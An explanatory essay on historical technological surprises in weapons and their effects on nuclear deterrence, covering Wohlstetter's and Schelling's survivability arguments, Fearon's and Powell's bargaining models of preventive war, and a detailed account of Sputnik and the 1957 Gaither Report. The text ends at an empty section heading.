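# Historical technological surprises in weapons and their effects on deterrence

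## What a technological surprise in weapons is and how it can weaken deterrence

A technological surprise in weapons is a weapons-related advance whose existence, timing or use decision makers did not expect and which upsets their planning assumptions. The Cold War between the United States and the Soviet Union produced several, from the launch of the first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957 to the guided bombs of the 1991 Gulf War. Such surprises can weaken deterrence, which means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it would gain. A state that deters by threatening retaliation has to know roughly what its rival could do to the weapons it would retaliate with, and a new weapon can make that knowledge out of date.

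People are asking this question again because artificial intelligence may shorten the development cycle, which runs from concept through design, testing and production to the weapon's use by trained units. A rival would then have less time to notice an advance and respond to it.

### Forces that can strike back

In the 1950s most Western writers on strategy thought that deterrence came automatically once both sides had nuclear weapons. Wohlstetter (1958) argued against this in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. One journalist had written that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter assumed that the ten bombers were at ten separate bases, in shelters strong enough to survive anywhere outside the lip of a bomb crater, and still estimated the chance of one of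 them surviving the attack at about one in a million. On this argument, deterrence requires a second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that would survive an enemy's first strike and could retaliate. Counterforce attacks, which target an enemy's weapons, above all its nuclear forces, rather than its cities, threaten such a force.

Survival is only one of six hurdles on Wohlstetter's list. A retaliatory force must operate in peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents. It must survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory with enough fuel, get through the air defences and destroy targets that shelters or evacuation may protect. A technological surprise weakens deterrence by raising one of these hurdles in a way the defender has not planned for. More accurate missiles make the force less likely to survive, and missile defences make the surviving missiles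 less likely to reach their targets. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, describes the fear that precise conventional weapons would destroy most of a country's nuclear forces on the ground and missile defences would intercept the few that got away. Acton adds that such fears can cause anxiety in a crisis whether or not they are technically justified.

In a 1956 book, the physicist Patrick Blackett judged it fairly safe to disregard the possibility that the military had some secret device that completely altered the situation. A few pages later, he called it unlikely that the Americans had made a hydrogen bomb small enough for an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a land-based missile that can reach another continent. In fact they had made one, which according to Wohlstetter invalidated Blackett's calculations and much of his optimism about the balance.

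Defensive remedies existed, and Wohlstetter compared what they cost each side. Spreading bombers over more bases forces the enemy to mount a bigger raid, but the enemy can deliver one extra weapon for much less than the price of one extra base. Analysts call this comparison the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to cancel a given amount of the other side's spending on weapons.

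### A numerical case

*The strategy of conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) gives the example of a defender that decides 100 of its missiles must survive for retaliation to deter. Each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one of the defender's. The attacker needs just over 200 missiles if the defender has 200. It needs more than 800 if the defender has 400, because it must then destroy three-quarters of them, and more than 2,400 if the defender has 800. A treaty that holds both sides to low numbers could therefore make a first strike easier, contrary to ordinary thinking about disarmament.

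The figure of 100 was similar to other estimates of the time. *Stability* (1958), a classified American paper from October of that year, estimated that fewer than 100 delivered Soviet missiles could destroy the United States beyond recovery.

Suppose each side has 400 missiles with one warhead each, and only their accuracy changes. If *p* is the chance that a missile destroys its target, a side that fires all its missiles, one at each enemy missile, leaves the other with 400 × (1 − *p*) missiles on average.

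- At *p* = 0.5, 200 missiles survive. That is twice the required number, and the force deters.
- At *p* = 0.9, 40 survive. By its owner's own standard the force no longer deters.

The tipping point is *p* = 0.75. Neither side has added a single missile, and an observer who only counted missiles would have seen nothing happen. (The sum is crude. It deals in averages and leaves out bombers and submarines, which real planners had to include.)

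### Crisis stability and arms-race stability

The same numbers show why strategists worried about crises. At *p* = 0.9, whichever side fires first leaves the other with 40 missiles, so waiting is risky. The two sides lack crisis stability, a condition in which neither side gains by striking first in a crisis. Each may then consider the other's fear as well as its own. Schelling's *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) is an attempt to model how two rational players compound each other's worry until a small initial probability of attack becomes a larger one.

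They also lack arms-race stability, which means that neither side has a strong reason to build more or newer weapons. One side can get back to 100 surviving missiles by building 60 more. Its rival then faces 460 accurate missiles instead of 400 and needs 514 of its own to have 100 survive. If both sides keep responding this way, the buildup levels off only at 1,000 missiles each, whereas 200 each would have been enough at the old accuracy.

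Acton treats the two kinds of stability as one phenomenon on different timescales. A state that fears for its nuclear forces can use them within minutes or days, raise their alert level within hours or days, move existing weapons within months, or build new ones over years. No state has used nuclear weapons out of fear of an impending nuclear attack, but states have responded in all the slower ways. In August 1978 the United States raised the alert at five bomber bases and dispersed aircraft from them after two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the East Coast. In early 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that the Americans had examined a first-strike plan the previous summer, which was part of the reason he sent missiles to Cuba.

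Scholars disagree about how much any of this explains war. Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, finds little historical evidence that surprise attacks, accidents or arms races have by themselves been the main causes of modern wars. The location of Japan's 1941 attack on Pearl Harbor surprised the Americans, but the Roosevelt administration had already taken a diplomatic position that all sides understood made war very likely. Britain and France had the most intense arms race of the mid-nineteenth century, a naval one, but never fought each other over it. Acton concedes that politics drives conflict. Following the political scientist Robert Jervis, he replies that defenders of the idea never claimed otherwise, since they hold that crisis instability does its damage when a serious quarrel already exists. This makes the historical record harder to interpret, because if nothing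 happened after a surprise, deterrence may have held, or there may have been no quarrel serious enough to test it.

A second dispute concerns how easily a new weapon can undermine a large nuclear force. According to the theory of mutually assured destruction, once both sides have large arsenals that can survive a first strike, neither can launch a nuclear war without being destroyed in return, and further weapons are useless. Green (2020), in *The Revolution that Failed*, objects that the superpowers did not behave as if they believed this. The United States spent heavily in the 1970s on weapons able to destroy Soviet missiles, and Green thinks it had reason to, because the balance was more delicate than the theory allows. Charles Glaser, a reviewer in *Roundtable XXIII-11* (Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues, 2021), answers that the balance was sturdier than Green claims. If Glaser is right,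 a surprise between well-armed rivals can waste a great deal of money and damage relations, but it will hardly ever make an attack worthwhile.

### Kinds of surprise

*Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026) defines its subject as technological developments that "significantly and unexpectedly invalidate core planning assumptions", alter a strategic domain and so require a major response. Including the response in the definition makes it hard to use for measuring effects. If an advance counts as a surprise only when governments respond to it in a major way, every surprise will have large consequences by definition. Langan Riekhof and Lin partly acknowledge this when they call the label "somewhat discretionary". The definition at the start of this section avoids the problem by leaving out the response.

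Their scheme also separates the things a decision maker can fail to expect. Four of them matter most for weapons.

In rare cases, the **existence** of the weapon is itself a surprise. The National Academies' *Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026) gives the example of stealth aircraft, which the United States developed in a highly classified programme from the 1970s to get past Soviet radar.

A surprise in timing occurs when an expected weapon arrives early. The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in August 1949. In a July 1948 memorandum to the president, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency had given mid-1953 as the most probable date and mid-1950 as the earliest possible one.

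A technological surprise can come from a new use of familiar technology. Langan Riekhof and Lin point out that the Soviet missiles in Cuba were shocking because of their location, not because the missiles were new. In the Second World War, British aircraft dropped metal strips, known as chaff, to confuse German radar. The Germans had tested a similar device but, according to the National Academies, shelved it for fear that the British would learn of it and develop a countermeasure.

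A surprise of **spread** occurs when a known technology reaches many users faster than planners expected. Cheap camera drones in Ukraine are partly a surprise of this kind and partly a surprise of use, since soldiers used hobby drones to spot targets for artillery and drop grenades.

Tracy (2026), in *Technological Surprise and Normalization Through Use*, counts weapons that fall short of expectations as technological surprises, along with those that exceed them, and regards shortfalls as frequent. This matters for deterrence because governments act on their expectations long before a battle tests them, so a weapon that never works can still frighten a rival into building something in response.

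### Whose surprise?

An advance may surprise some groups but not others. The Chinese company DeepSeek shocked policymakers in Washington when it released its R1 model in 2025. Langan Riekhof and Lin say that most AI researchers had expected it from published papers and patents, and they attribute the shock to officials talking too rarely with researchers.

American leaders expected a Soviet satellite before Sputnik, but the public did not. Ryan and Keeley (2017), in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, show that American intelligence analysts forecast in December 1955 that the Soviets would have a simple satellite by 1958, and judged in March 1957 that they could launch one before the end of that year. President Eisenhower had read the warnings and stayed calm, while the press and the public, who had not read them, were alarmed. This history is hard to reconcile with Langan Riekhof and Lin, who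 list Sputnik as a strategic surprise to the United States but require the surprised party to be a decision maker. They allow that a leader can be warned and still be surprised, but Eisenhower's reaction does not look like that, although he was unprepared for how much other people would care.

In each episode, it matters whether the specialists, the leaders or the public were surprised. A leader who was not surprised may still have to order missiles because voters are frightened.

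### Five episodes and how to compare them

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957, and Americans took the rocket that carried it as a sign that Soviet ICBMs would soon be ready. That alarm led many American officials and politicians to believe until 1961 in a "missile gap", the mistaken idea that the Soviet Union was building, or would soon have, far more ICBMs than the United States.

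The third episode began in 1970, when the United States started to deploy multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), warheads carried on one missile that can each strike a different target. The Soviet Union followed in the mid-1970s, and American strategists began to fear that their own missile silos were vulnerable. On 23 March 1983 President Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on ballistic missile defence that never produced the shield he had described. Precision-guided munitions, which are bombs and missiles that steer themselves to a target, developed over a longer period. American planners made them part of a strategy to offset Soviet advantages, and the Gulf War of 1991 demonstrated their effectiveness to the world.

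These cases are very different, and one of them, the missile gap, was a mistaken belief about numbers. Four dates make them comparable: the first warning that reached decision makers, the first demonstration, the first deployment, and the rival's answer. Between warning and deployment, the rival has time to prepare, but it might also be tempted to launch a preventive attack, one made now because it expects the other side to be stronger later. The time from deployment to answer is the window of vulnerability, when one side has fielded a new weapon and the rival has not yet fielded an answer. An episode may lack one of these dates. For instance, no one ever deployed Reagan's shield, so any Soviet answer was a response to the plan for it.

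There are also four effects to look for: crises or war, build-ups of weapons, changes of alert or posture, and negotiations. The first three follow the timescales that Acton sets out. Negotiations belong with them because, as Gavin notes, the idea of stability arguably supplied the reasoning behind the 1972 arms control treaties, and because a new weapon can give two rivals a reason to bargain as well as to build. Dates also help to identify effects, since a build-up that planners had approved before the first warning was not caused by the surprise, even if politicians later cited the surprise to defend it.

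## What bargaining theory predicts when a rival's weapons improve suddenly

A state that learns of a rival's coming weapon may want to attack before the weapon is ready. The rival would much rather make concessions than be attacked, and because war would harm both, some bargain should leave each better off than fighting would. Fearon (1995) points out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that most accounts of preventive war don't explain why the two sides fail to reach such a bargain.

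Fearon's own explanation is a commitment problem, which arises when a deal would be better for both sides than war, but one side will later have a reason to break it and nobody can enforce it. A state that is about to field a better weapon can promise to stay moderate, but once it has the weapon it can demand more, and its weaker rival will have to give way.

In 1914, for example, German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise that it would never press Germany's ally Austria-Hungary too hard in the Balkans, but Fearon thinks such a promise was so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. In Fearon's account, a declining state attacks to avoid the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it never expects the stronger rival to attack.

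### The condition for a preventive attack

In Fearon's model, two states divide a prize worth 1 in each of infinitely many periods. In each period, the rising state names the share it wants, and the declining state accepts or goes to war. The winner of a war keeps the whole prize from then on. The rising state would win with probability *p*₁ now and with a higher probability *p*₂ from the next period onward. Both states value each period at δ times the one before, where δ is below 1. War costs the declining state *c*, in the same units as the prize.

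After the shift, the rising state will demand as much as the declining state would concede to avoid a war, which is *p*₂ + *c*(1 − δ). Before the shift, the most it can offer is the whole prize for one period. The declining state compares that one good period, and the poor ones that follow, with a war at today's odds. It attacks if

δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)²

Suppose a new weapon will raise the rising state's chance of winning a war from 0.5 to 0.9, and the discount factor δ is 0.9. A prize worth 1 per period is then worth 10 in total. If the declining state's loss from fighting, *c*, is 1, war now is worth half of 10, minus 1, or 4. Peace is worth only 1, because the declining state gets the whole prize today but nothing from tomorrow, when the rising state will demand all of it. The declining state therefore attacks. If *c* is 50, war is worth −45, so it prefers peace.

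The formula assumes that the rising state's later demand is no larger than the prize, which in this example is true only up to *c* = 1. Taken literally, it implies that war stops being worthwhile for the declining state at *c* = 31, but the true cutoff is 4, because the rising state cannot take more than the whole prize. Above 4, the declining state would not attack however large the surprise, even if the new weapon made the rising state certain to win.

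This is why a second-strike force can absorb a technological surprise. If the rising state could retaliate with nuclear weapons, *c* is enormous, and a change in who would win a war hardly affects the decision. (The model values the worst possible peace at zero. A government that expected massacre or enslavement would value it lower and would tolerate a higher cost of war.)

But a surprise can also change *c*. When the missiles in the earlier example became accurate enough to leave an enemy with 40 surviving weapons instead of 200, their owner faced much less retaliation, so *c* fell. Between nuclear powers, then, weapons that threaten the retaliatory force should worry us far more than weapons that would only win battles. Green and Glaser disagree about how delicate the Cold War balance was because they disagree about the size of *c*.

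Fearon notes that the rising state may gain by limiting its own new strength, or by giving some of it away, if that removes the reason to attack it. Arms control is one way to do this, but each side must be able to check that the other has kept to the limits, which is hard when the weapon is secret.

### Why speed matters

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, generalises the argument. Peace saves the resources that war would destroy, and the two sides can bargain only over that saving. Bargaining breaks down if the rising state's power grows by more than the saving can cover from one period to the next. Powell writes *d* for the fraction of the prize that war destroys. In the notation above, the declining state attacks if (δ*p*₂ − *p*₁)(1 − *d*) > *d*.

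With the same jump from 0.5 to 0.9 and δ again at 0.9, the declining state attacks if war would destroy less than about 24 per cent of the prize. If the same rise takes four periods, in steps of 0.1, the declining state can enjoy good terms for four periods instead of one before the bad terms arrive, so it attacks only if war would destroy less than about 8 per cent.

The difference comes entirely from impatience. If δ is 0.99, the cutoffs are 28 per cent for the jump and 27 per cent for the gradual rise, because leaders who value the distant future almost as much as the present add up all four steps. Whether a shift counts as fast therefore depends on how far ahead a government plans. This arithmetic also omits that a slow shift gives the declining state time to develop a response, so it may never have to accept the bad terms.

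Under Powell's condition, no shift of any size can justify a war that would destroy half the prize or more.

Powell also finds that the same mechanism underlies crisis instability. A state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first, which shifts the odds against it within hours instead of years. If striking first instead of second improves a side's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, two patient states have no stable terms of peace unless war would destroy at least a sixth of the prize.

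Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage has ever caused a war by itself. The European powers of July 1914 held extreme views about the advantage of attacking first, but they had been at peace with the same weapons until then. More plausibly, a first-strike advantage leaves fewer workable settlements, which makes an existing dispute harder to resolve. Fearon also reports that in 1989 Powell rejected Schelling's model of reciprocal fear between rational opponents.

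### When the date of the shift is uncertain

The argument so far assumes that both states know exactly when the odds will change. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe 2012) drops that assumption. In its model, one state has a new weapon and its rival is trying to get it, with some probability of success in each period.

Suppose the owner would win a war with probability 0.9 today and 0.5 once the rival has the weapon too. War would cost each side a tenth of the prize in every period, and the discount factor δ is 0.9. The owner attacks only if the rival has more than a one-in-nine chance of getting the weapon in the next period. If war would cost each side a fifth of the prize, the owner does not attack, however likely the rival is to get the weapon.

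In practice, a weapons programme usually becomes more likely to succeed as it goes on. A state that already has the weapon therefore does best to wait until its rival is close to finishing before it attacks, since this delays the losses of war. The risk is that the rival may "get lucky" and finish early.

Bas and Coe think this helps explain why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union before the Soviet atomic test of 1949. In June 1946 President Truman wrote himself a note about getting plenty of atomic bombs and dropping one on Stalin, and senior officials seriously discussed preventive war. But American intelligence expected the Soviet bomb years later than it came, so there seemed to be plenty of time. After the test surprised them and the Korean War began, the Americans carried out in two years a military build-up they could have started in 1946.

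Other historians say that the United States did not attack because it had demobilised and had few bombs, or because its leaders thought an unprovoked attack immoral. Bas and Coe admit that their model cannot show which of these explanations is right. They treat the shift in power as complete when the Americans detected the Soviet test, which is convenient for their argument. But the Soviet Union still had very few bombs then, and the United States had rearmed by 1952. If the Americans had held back only because they misjudged when the Soviets would get the bomb, they should have been more tempted to attack in the early 1950s than they were. The moral or military objections to war must have mattered a good deal.

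In the Musket Wars in New Zealand, one side did use a temporary advantage. In the early nineteenth century the northern Maori tribes acquired muskets from European traders and attacked tribes that had none, knowing that the traders would soon reach those tribes as well. The fighting lasted almost thirty years and by some estimates reduced the Maori population by more than a quarter. The wars fit bargaining theory, since the advantage was large and temporary and the victims could not retaliate in kind. They also fit a simpler explanation, that tribes with muskets attacked because winning had become easy.

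Uncertainty about whether a rival has a weapons programme can also lead to war. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that if everyone can see investment in weapons, peace prevails, because the threat of preventive war deters any state from attempting a large and rapid shift in power. If a state can hide the investment, it may try to present its rivals with a finished weapon. Knowing this, the rivals may attack without conclusive evidence. In 2003, for example, the United States and Britain invaded Iraq, citing stockpiles of banned weapons that their forces never found.

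This is compatible with Bas and Coe's finding that a state protects itself by concealing its progress, because the two models concern different kinds of ignorance. Bas and Coe assume that the observer knows about the programme and must estimate how far it has got. Successful secrecy keeps that estimate low, as it did for the Soviets. Debs and Monteiro deal with an observer who does not know whether a programme exists, and who cannot distinguish a state without one from a state that is hiding it well.

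In a later model, Bas and Coe's *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), a state sees only occasional signs of its rival's progress towards nuclear weapons. Chance alone can then lead to a weapon that arrives by surprise, a crisis over suspected progress, or a "mistaken" preventive war. The model also implies that better monitoring, or efforts to delay a programme, may encourage a state to seek nuclear weapons.

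A government cannot attack to stop a weapon it has never imagined. It might still worry about whatever its rival will invent next, but Bas and Coe think this gives little reason for war, because most new technologies change the balance only modestly. A preventive attack is more likely when a government sees a weapon coming and thinks it understands the weapon's effects.

### Windows of opportunity

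A state has what strategists call a window of opportunity when its odds in a war are better now than they will be later. While one state is still developing a new weapon, its rival has such a window. After deployment, the weapon's owner has one for as long as the rival's window of vulnerability lasts. The technological leader can therefore be a declining state in Fearon's sense. The United States was one from 1945 to 1949, when it was the only nuclear power and expected to lose that monopoly. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies this argument to states racing to build superintelligent AI.

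Lebow's *Windows of opportunity* (1984) examines whether states go to war to exploit a temporary military advantage. The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought they did, and wrote that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon quotes Taylor but is more cautious about his own example, Germany in 1914. German leaders accepted a serious risk of war with Russia, yet they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. Fear of Russian growth made them more willing to take that risk, but other causes helped turn it into war. Fearon also cites the political scientist Jack Levy, who concluded that preventive motives are rarely enough to cause a war by themselves.

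In *Domestic Structure and Preventive War*, Schweller (1992) finds that shifts in power have only sometimes led to war, and that the type of government affected whether they did. Declining authoritarian leaders preferred preventive war, while declining democracies accommodated the challenger, formed defensive alliances or built up their own strength. Schweller claims that no democracy had ever started a preventive war. The 2003 invasion of Iraq appears to contradict that claim, which depended on definitions even in 1992. For example, Fearon describes the 1991 war for Kuwait as an effort to stop Iraq from gaining a hold over the oil market. That motive is preventive, but Iraq had started the fighting by invading Kuwait.

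Fear of a preventive attack can itself start a war. Bas and Coe draw on recent, disputed histories of the Six-Day War of 1967, which argue that Israel saw Egyptian troop movements as the prelude to an attack on its nuclear programme and struck first to avert it. Neither country had a deliverable nuclear weapon at the time.

On this evidence, governments are tempted to attack during a window of opportunity but usually resist. They have most reason to resist when the other side can retaliate, as the United States and the Soviet Union could for most of the Cold War. For rivals like these, the theory predicts military build-ups and hard bargaining far more often than attacks.

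### Whether to show a new weapon

A secret weapon cannot deter anyone, and it can cause a war through Fearon's other main mechanism, private information. Suppose a state has secretly raised its chance of winning a war from 0.5 to 0.9, and fighting would cost each side a tenth of the prize. The state would rather fight than accept less than 0.8 of the prize, but its rival still believes the odds are even and will concede no more than 0.6. If both knew the true odds, they would both accept any split that gave the stronger state at least 0.8.

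Announcing the weapon does not help, because a state without one could make the same announcement. Fearon proves for a closely related case that unsupported talk does not change the risk of war. A demonstration would be convincing, but it might teach the rival how to defeat the weapon. If the odds then fell back to 0.5, the state would have gained nothing by revealing its secret.

In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), Brendan Green and Austin Long note that most earlier scholars saw little incentive for states to reveal capabilities that depend on secrecy. They think this needs qualifying for long peacetime competitions, when a state wants political influence from weapons it may never use in battle. The state is more likely to reveal a capability that it could duplicate, since losing it would hurt less. It is also more likely to reveal a capability when it doubts that the rival could counter it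 effectively.

If they are right, the weapons that governments keep hidden will tend to be unique and easy to counter once known. Their surprise could be severe at the start of a war but fade quickly as the enemy adapts. The simple German version of chaff, shelved during the war, fits this pattern. In *Correspondence*, Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) discuss another danger of disclosure, that the technology may spread.

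States can also reveal a weapon to mislead. *Selective Disclosure*, Mahnken's study from the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, an American defence research institute, discusses showing rivals just enough to make them spend money on defences against something they only partly understand. The weapon does not have to work especially well for this. Its first demonstration is a political decision as much as a technical event, and the rival has to judge how much of the display to believe.

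### What the models leave out

Fearon, and Powell in most of his analysis, treat each state as a single rational decision maker. Powell relaxes this assumption by dividing one state into a ruling faction and an opposition. Suppose the rulers have an even chance of keeping power if they settle a dispute and a 90 per cent chance if they fight and win. They have an even chance of winning the war, and whichever faction is out of power gets a fifth of the state's resources. If war would destroy less than about 19 per cent of the prize, these rulers would reject any settlement the other state would accept, even though the military balance has not changed. Leaders with something to gain at home can therefore have reason to go to war after a minor surprise, or without one.

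The models described so far also assume that weapons cost nothing, although a technological surprise often harms a state by forcing it to spend more. In a 1953 letter to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower wrote that the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but he feared that paying for deterrence indefinitely "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". Powell shows that this fear is coherent. If deterring a rival forever costs more than the expected cost of trying to eliminate it, a state may prefer to fight even though deterrence would have worked. Each new weapon that requires an expensive response raises the cost of deterrence and so makes war relatively more attractive. Eisenhower did not go to war, however. His letter is good evidence that he considered the problem, but weaker evidence that the problem drives governments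 to attack.

The theory also leaves out chance. Gartzke (1999) argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why one particular crisis ended in war is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. Fearon concedes part of this. States can never fully bind themselves and always have secrets, so neither fact can explain why war breaks out in one year and not another. The size of the shift in power and the cost of war do vary, so the theory can at least be used to identify which situations are more dangerous.

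Misperception is the theory's most serious gap for technological surprises. Fearon says he knows of no clear case in any international crisis where leaders took an opponent's firmness as a sign that it was militarily stronger than they had thought, though they often revised their view of its willingness to fight. If he is right, a government that misjudges a rival's weapons may continue to do so throughout a crisis, whatever the rival does. Governments can act only on the odds they believe in, so an American president who wrongly thought in 1960 that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in missiles would have faced the same calculation as one who had good evidence for it.

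## Sputnik in the records of 1957 and 1958

Historians can follow what American leaders believed in the autumn of 1957 almost day by day, because the United States has declassified its intelligence estimates and the minutes of its most senior meetings. Pollsters also asked the public about satellites at the time. On this evidence, Sputnik surprised fewer people than is commonly believed, and some of the worst alarm came weeks after the launch.

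### Two announced satellites

In October 1954 an international council of scientists called for satellite launches during the International Geophysical Year, a joint research programme that would run from July 1957 to December 1958. The White House announced plans for an American satellite in July 1955, and the Soviet Union announced plans for its own soon afterwards.

The Eisenhower administration then chose the Navy's Vanguard rocket to launch the satellite, although two of its stages were still in development. The Army had offered a design based on its existing Redstone missile that could have been ready a year earlier. As Ryan and Keeley explain, Eisenhower wanted to keep military technology out of an unclassified project and to avoid delaying the missile programmes, which had higher priority. He also hoped that a harmless scientific satellite would establish every country's right to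 fly over the others in space, which the United States would need for reconnaissance satellites. In September 1956 an Army rocket climbed 682 miles and might have been able to put its last stage into orbit, according to American Heritage's *Ike Shrugged Off Sputnik* (2017). The Army had filled its nose cone with sand because the satellite project was assigned to the Navy.

American intelligence kept revising its forecasts. In January 1956 the CIA's scientific office judged that the Soviets could launch a satellite by early 1957 if they spared no expense. A Soviet scientist told a colleague in July 1957 that the launch would come in September or October, but a CIA report of 30 September gave the impression that it was not imminent. In a 1958 review, the agency admitted that it had estimated Soviet capability but had never predicted a launch.

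The Soviet Union had already tested its first ICBM, the R-7, before Sputnik. An R-7 flew successfully on 21 August 1957, and the Soviet news agency announced the test five days later. When a congressional subcommittee asked about the claim, the CIA's deputy director could neither confirm nor deny it. The same type of rocket launched Sputnik, and other countries could track the satellite for themselves. Sputnik mattered for deterrence mainly because it gave public support to a missile claim that the United States had been unable to check. It proved that the rocket was powerful, but not that a warhead would survive re-entry or land near its target.

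### What Eisenhower and his advisers made of it

At his news conference on 9 October 1957, Eisenhower said that the satellite raised his apprehensions "not one iota" (Eisenhower, 1957, *The President's News Conference*). In the same answer he conceded that the Soviets had a very powerful rocket and that this was important. He said of the August missile test that nobody could judge the weapon's usefulness in war without knowing its accuracy.

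Eisenhower was less frank about the warnings. When a reporter asked whether he had known a launch was imminent, he replied that various people had told him the Soviets were working on a satellite, but he did not know whether anyone had told him officially. But the CIA had briefed the National Security Council, his main forum for foreign and military policy, on Soviet satellite capabilities that January. Ryan and Keeley think he may have been protecting intelligence sources. These included the U-2 spy planes, whose flights over Soviet territory were secret and illegal.

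American specialists had expected a Soviet satellite but had underrated the rocket programme behind it. Allen Dulles, the CIA director, told the National Security Council on 10 October 1957 that the launch had not come as a surprise. He had reason to say this, since newspapers were accusing his agency of failure, but its estimates from before the launch support him. Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, added that Soviet skill in long-range rocketry was even more advanced than the Americans had supposed. Sputnik weighed 184 pounds, and Eisenhower relayed a suggestion that someone had misplaced the decimal point.

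Quarles also pointed out that Sputnik had flown over practically every country without protest, which helped to establish the principle Eisenhower wanted. The president told everyone to stand by the existing satellite plan. The minutes contain no proposal to put American forces on a higher alert.

### Alarm at home and abroad

On 3 November the Soviets launched a second satellite, which weighed 1,121 pounds and carried a dog. The Americans tried to launch a satellite on a Vanguard rocket on 6 December, but the rocket rose four feet, fell back and exploded in front of television cameras. An Army rocket put a 31-pound American satellite into orbit on 31 January 1958.

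Lehman (2016), a former director of the US arms control agency, argues in *"Sputnik-like" Events* that this contrast between Soviet success and American failure caused much of the damage. He thinks the government made matters worse by belittling Sputnik after promising a satellite of its own.

Ryan and Keeley write that Americans panicked, but polls suggest a milder reaction, at least to the first satellite. *American Reactions to Crisis* (1958), the record of a meeting held by the International Affairs Seminars of Washington, brings several of them together:

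- Gallup found that only about half the public was surprised. In a sample from Washington and Chicago, half thought the satellite had hurt American prestige, and 60 per cent expected the United States to make the next great advance.
- In a survey by the Opinion Research Corporation, 13 per cent thought the country had fallen dangerously behind. Another 36 per cent thought it was behind but would catch up, and 46 per cent thought it was at least level.
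- In Minnesota, 65 per cent thought the United States could launch a satellite within 30 days of the Soviet one.

At the seminar, the social psychologist Donald Michael concluded that if there had been any trauma, it had occurred in Washington. Politicians had taken the volume of news coverage as a measure of public concern.

Americans were gloomier when pollsters asked about missiles. *American Heritage* reports that Gallup soon found half of Americans believed the Soviets led in missiles and long-distance rockets. By early 1958 more than a third thought the Soviet Union could wipe out most American cities within a few hours. Eisenhower's popularity fell from almost 80 per cent in late 1956 to 50 per cent a year later, though a recession and the confrontation over school desegregation in Little Rock, Arkansas, probably contributed. Because the pollsters asked different questions at different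 times, their figures cannot measure how much the alarm grew. The public had expected an American satellite within a month but saw a rocket blow up instead, and the figures are at least consistent with Lehman's view that the American failures mattered.

Opinion abroad mattered for deterrence because both America's allies and the Soviets had to believe that the United States would keep its promise to defend those allies. Less than two weeks after the launch, the US Information Agency, the government's overseas publicity service, reported that allies were worried about a shift in the military balance and that near-hysteria in the United States was making them more worried, according to a NASA summary. The agency's *Impact of US and Soviet Space Programs on World Opinion* (1959) found that audiences everywhere tended to equate success in space with military power. West Europeans still trusted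 American technology in general, but they had not regained their old belief that the United States was far ahead of the Soviet Union.

None of this shows that allies had stopped relying on American protection. At the October council meeting, the acting secretary of state described their reaction as "pretty firm and good", though even the best of them needed reassurance.

### The Gaither Report

On 7 November, four days after the launch of the second Sputnik, a panel of outside experts called the Gaither Committee presented its findings to the National Security Council. Its report, *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1957), is usually called the Gaither Report after the panel's first chairman. Eisenhower's administration had commissioned the study in April, six months before the first Sputnik launch, to examine how to protect civilians in a nuclear war. More than ninety people worked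 on it.

The panel concluded that protecting the population depended mainly on Strategic Air Command's bombers, and that these were vulnerable to surprise attack. If tension was low and the bombers were not on alert, a Soviet raid might destroy most of them on the ground. American bombers could do the same to the Soviet force. The two sides therefore lacked crisis stability even before either had an operational ICBM.

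The panel then set out a timetable. Until 1959 or early 1960, the United States could make a decisive attack on the Soviet Union, and once enough bombers were on alert it could do so even after a surprise attack. From then until 1961 or 1962, the Soviet Union would probably have ICBMs able to destroy the bomber bases, and the United States would probably have neither a comparable missile force nor radars to detect the attack. This second period was a window of vulnerability for the United States. Bargaining theory would predict a temptation to attack during the earlier window of opportunity, but the panel remarked that it could be the best time to negotiate.

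Its proposals came in two groups. The more urgent ones would cost $19 billion over five years:

- get perhaps 500 bombers into the air within the warning time available, and later have bombers ready to leave within 7 to 22 minutes;
- spread the bombers over more bases and build blast-resistant shelters for many of them;
- build radars to give warning of a missile attack;
- raise the first planned force of ICBMs from 80 to 600, and of intermediate-range missiles from 60 to 240;
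- bring forward Polaris, a missile fired from submarines, and triple the planned fleet of six submarines.

A further $25 billion would have paid for air and missile defences and a nationwide fallout shelter programme. In its most expensive year, the whole plan would have added almost a third to the $38 billion annual defence budget.

Eisenhower told the council that the country must avoid both panic and complacency, and that Sputnik had perhaps been helpful. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, warned that if Americans built shelters their European allies could not afford, the United States could consider those allies lost. In a smaller meeting afterwards, Robert Sprague, the panel's director, said he was worried about the bombers because, on a recent day without an alert, relatively few could have taken off in time to escape an attack. He acknowledged that the Strategic Air Command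 had improved since then.

The panel's forecasts were poor. It thought the Soviet Union had probably overtaken the United States in developing ICBMs and would have a significant force of them by 1959, but the Soviet Union had no such force by then. The panel's warning about the bombers was better supported, because it depended on how quickly American crews could take off rather than on guesses about Soviet factories. Sputnik made both the forecasts and the warning more persuasive, and someone soon leaked the secret report to the newspapers.

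### What the United States did

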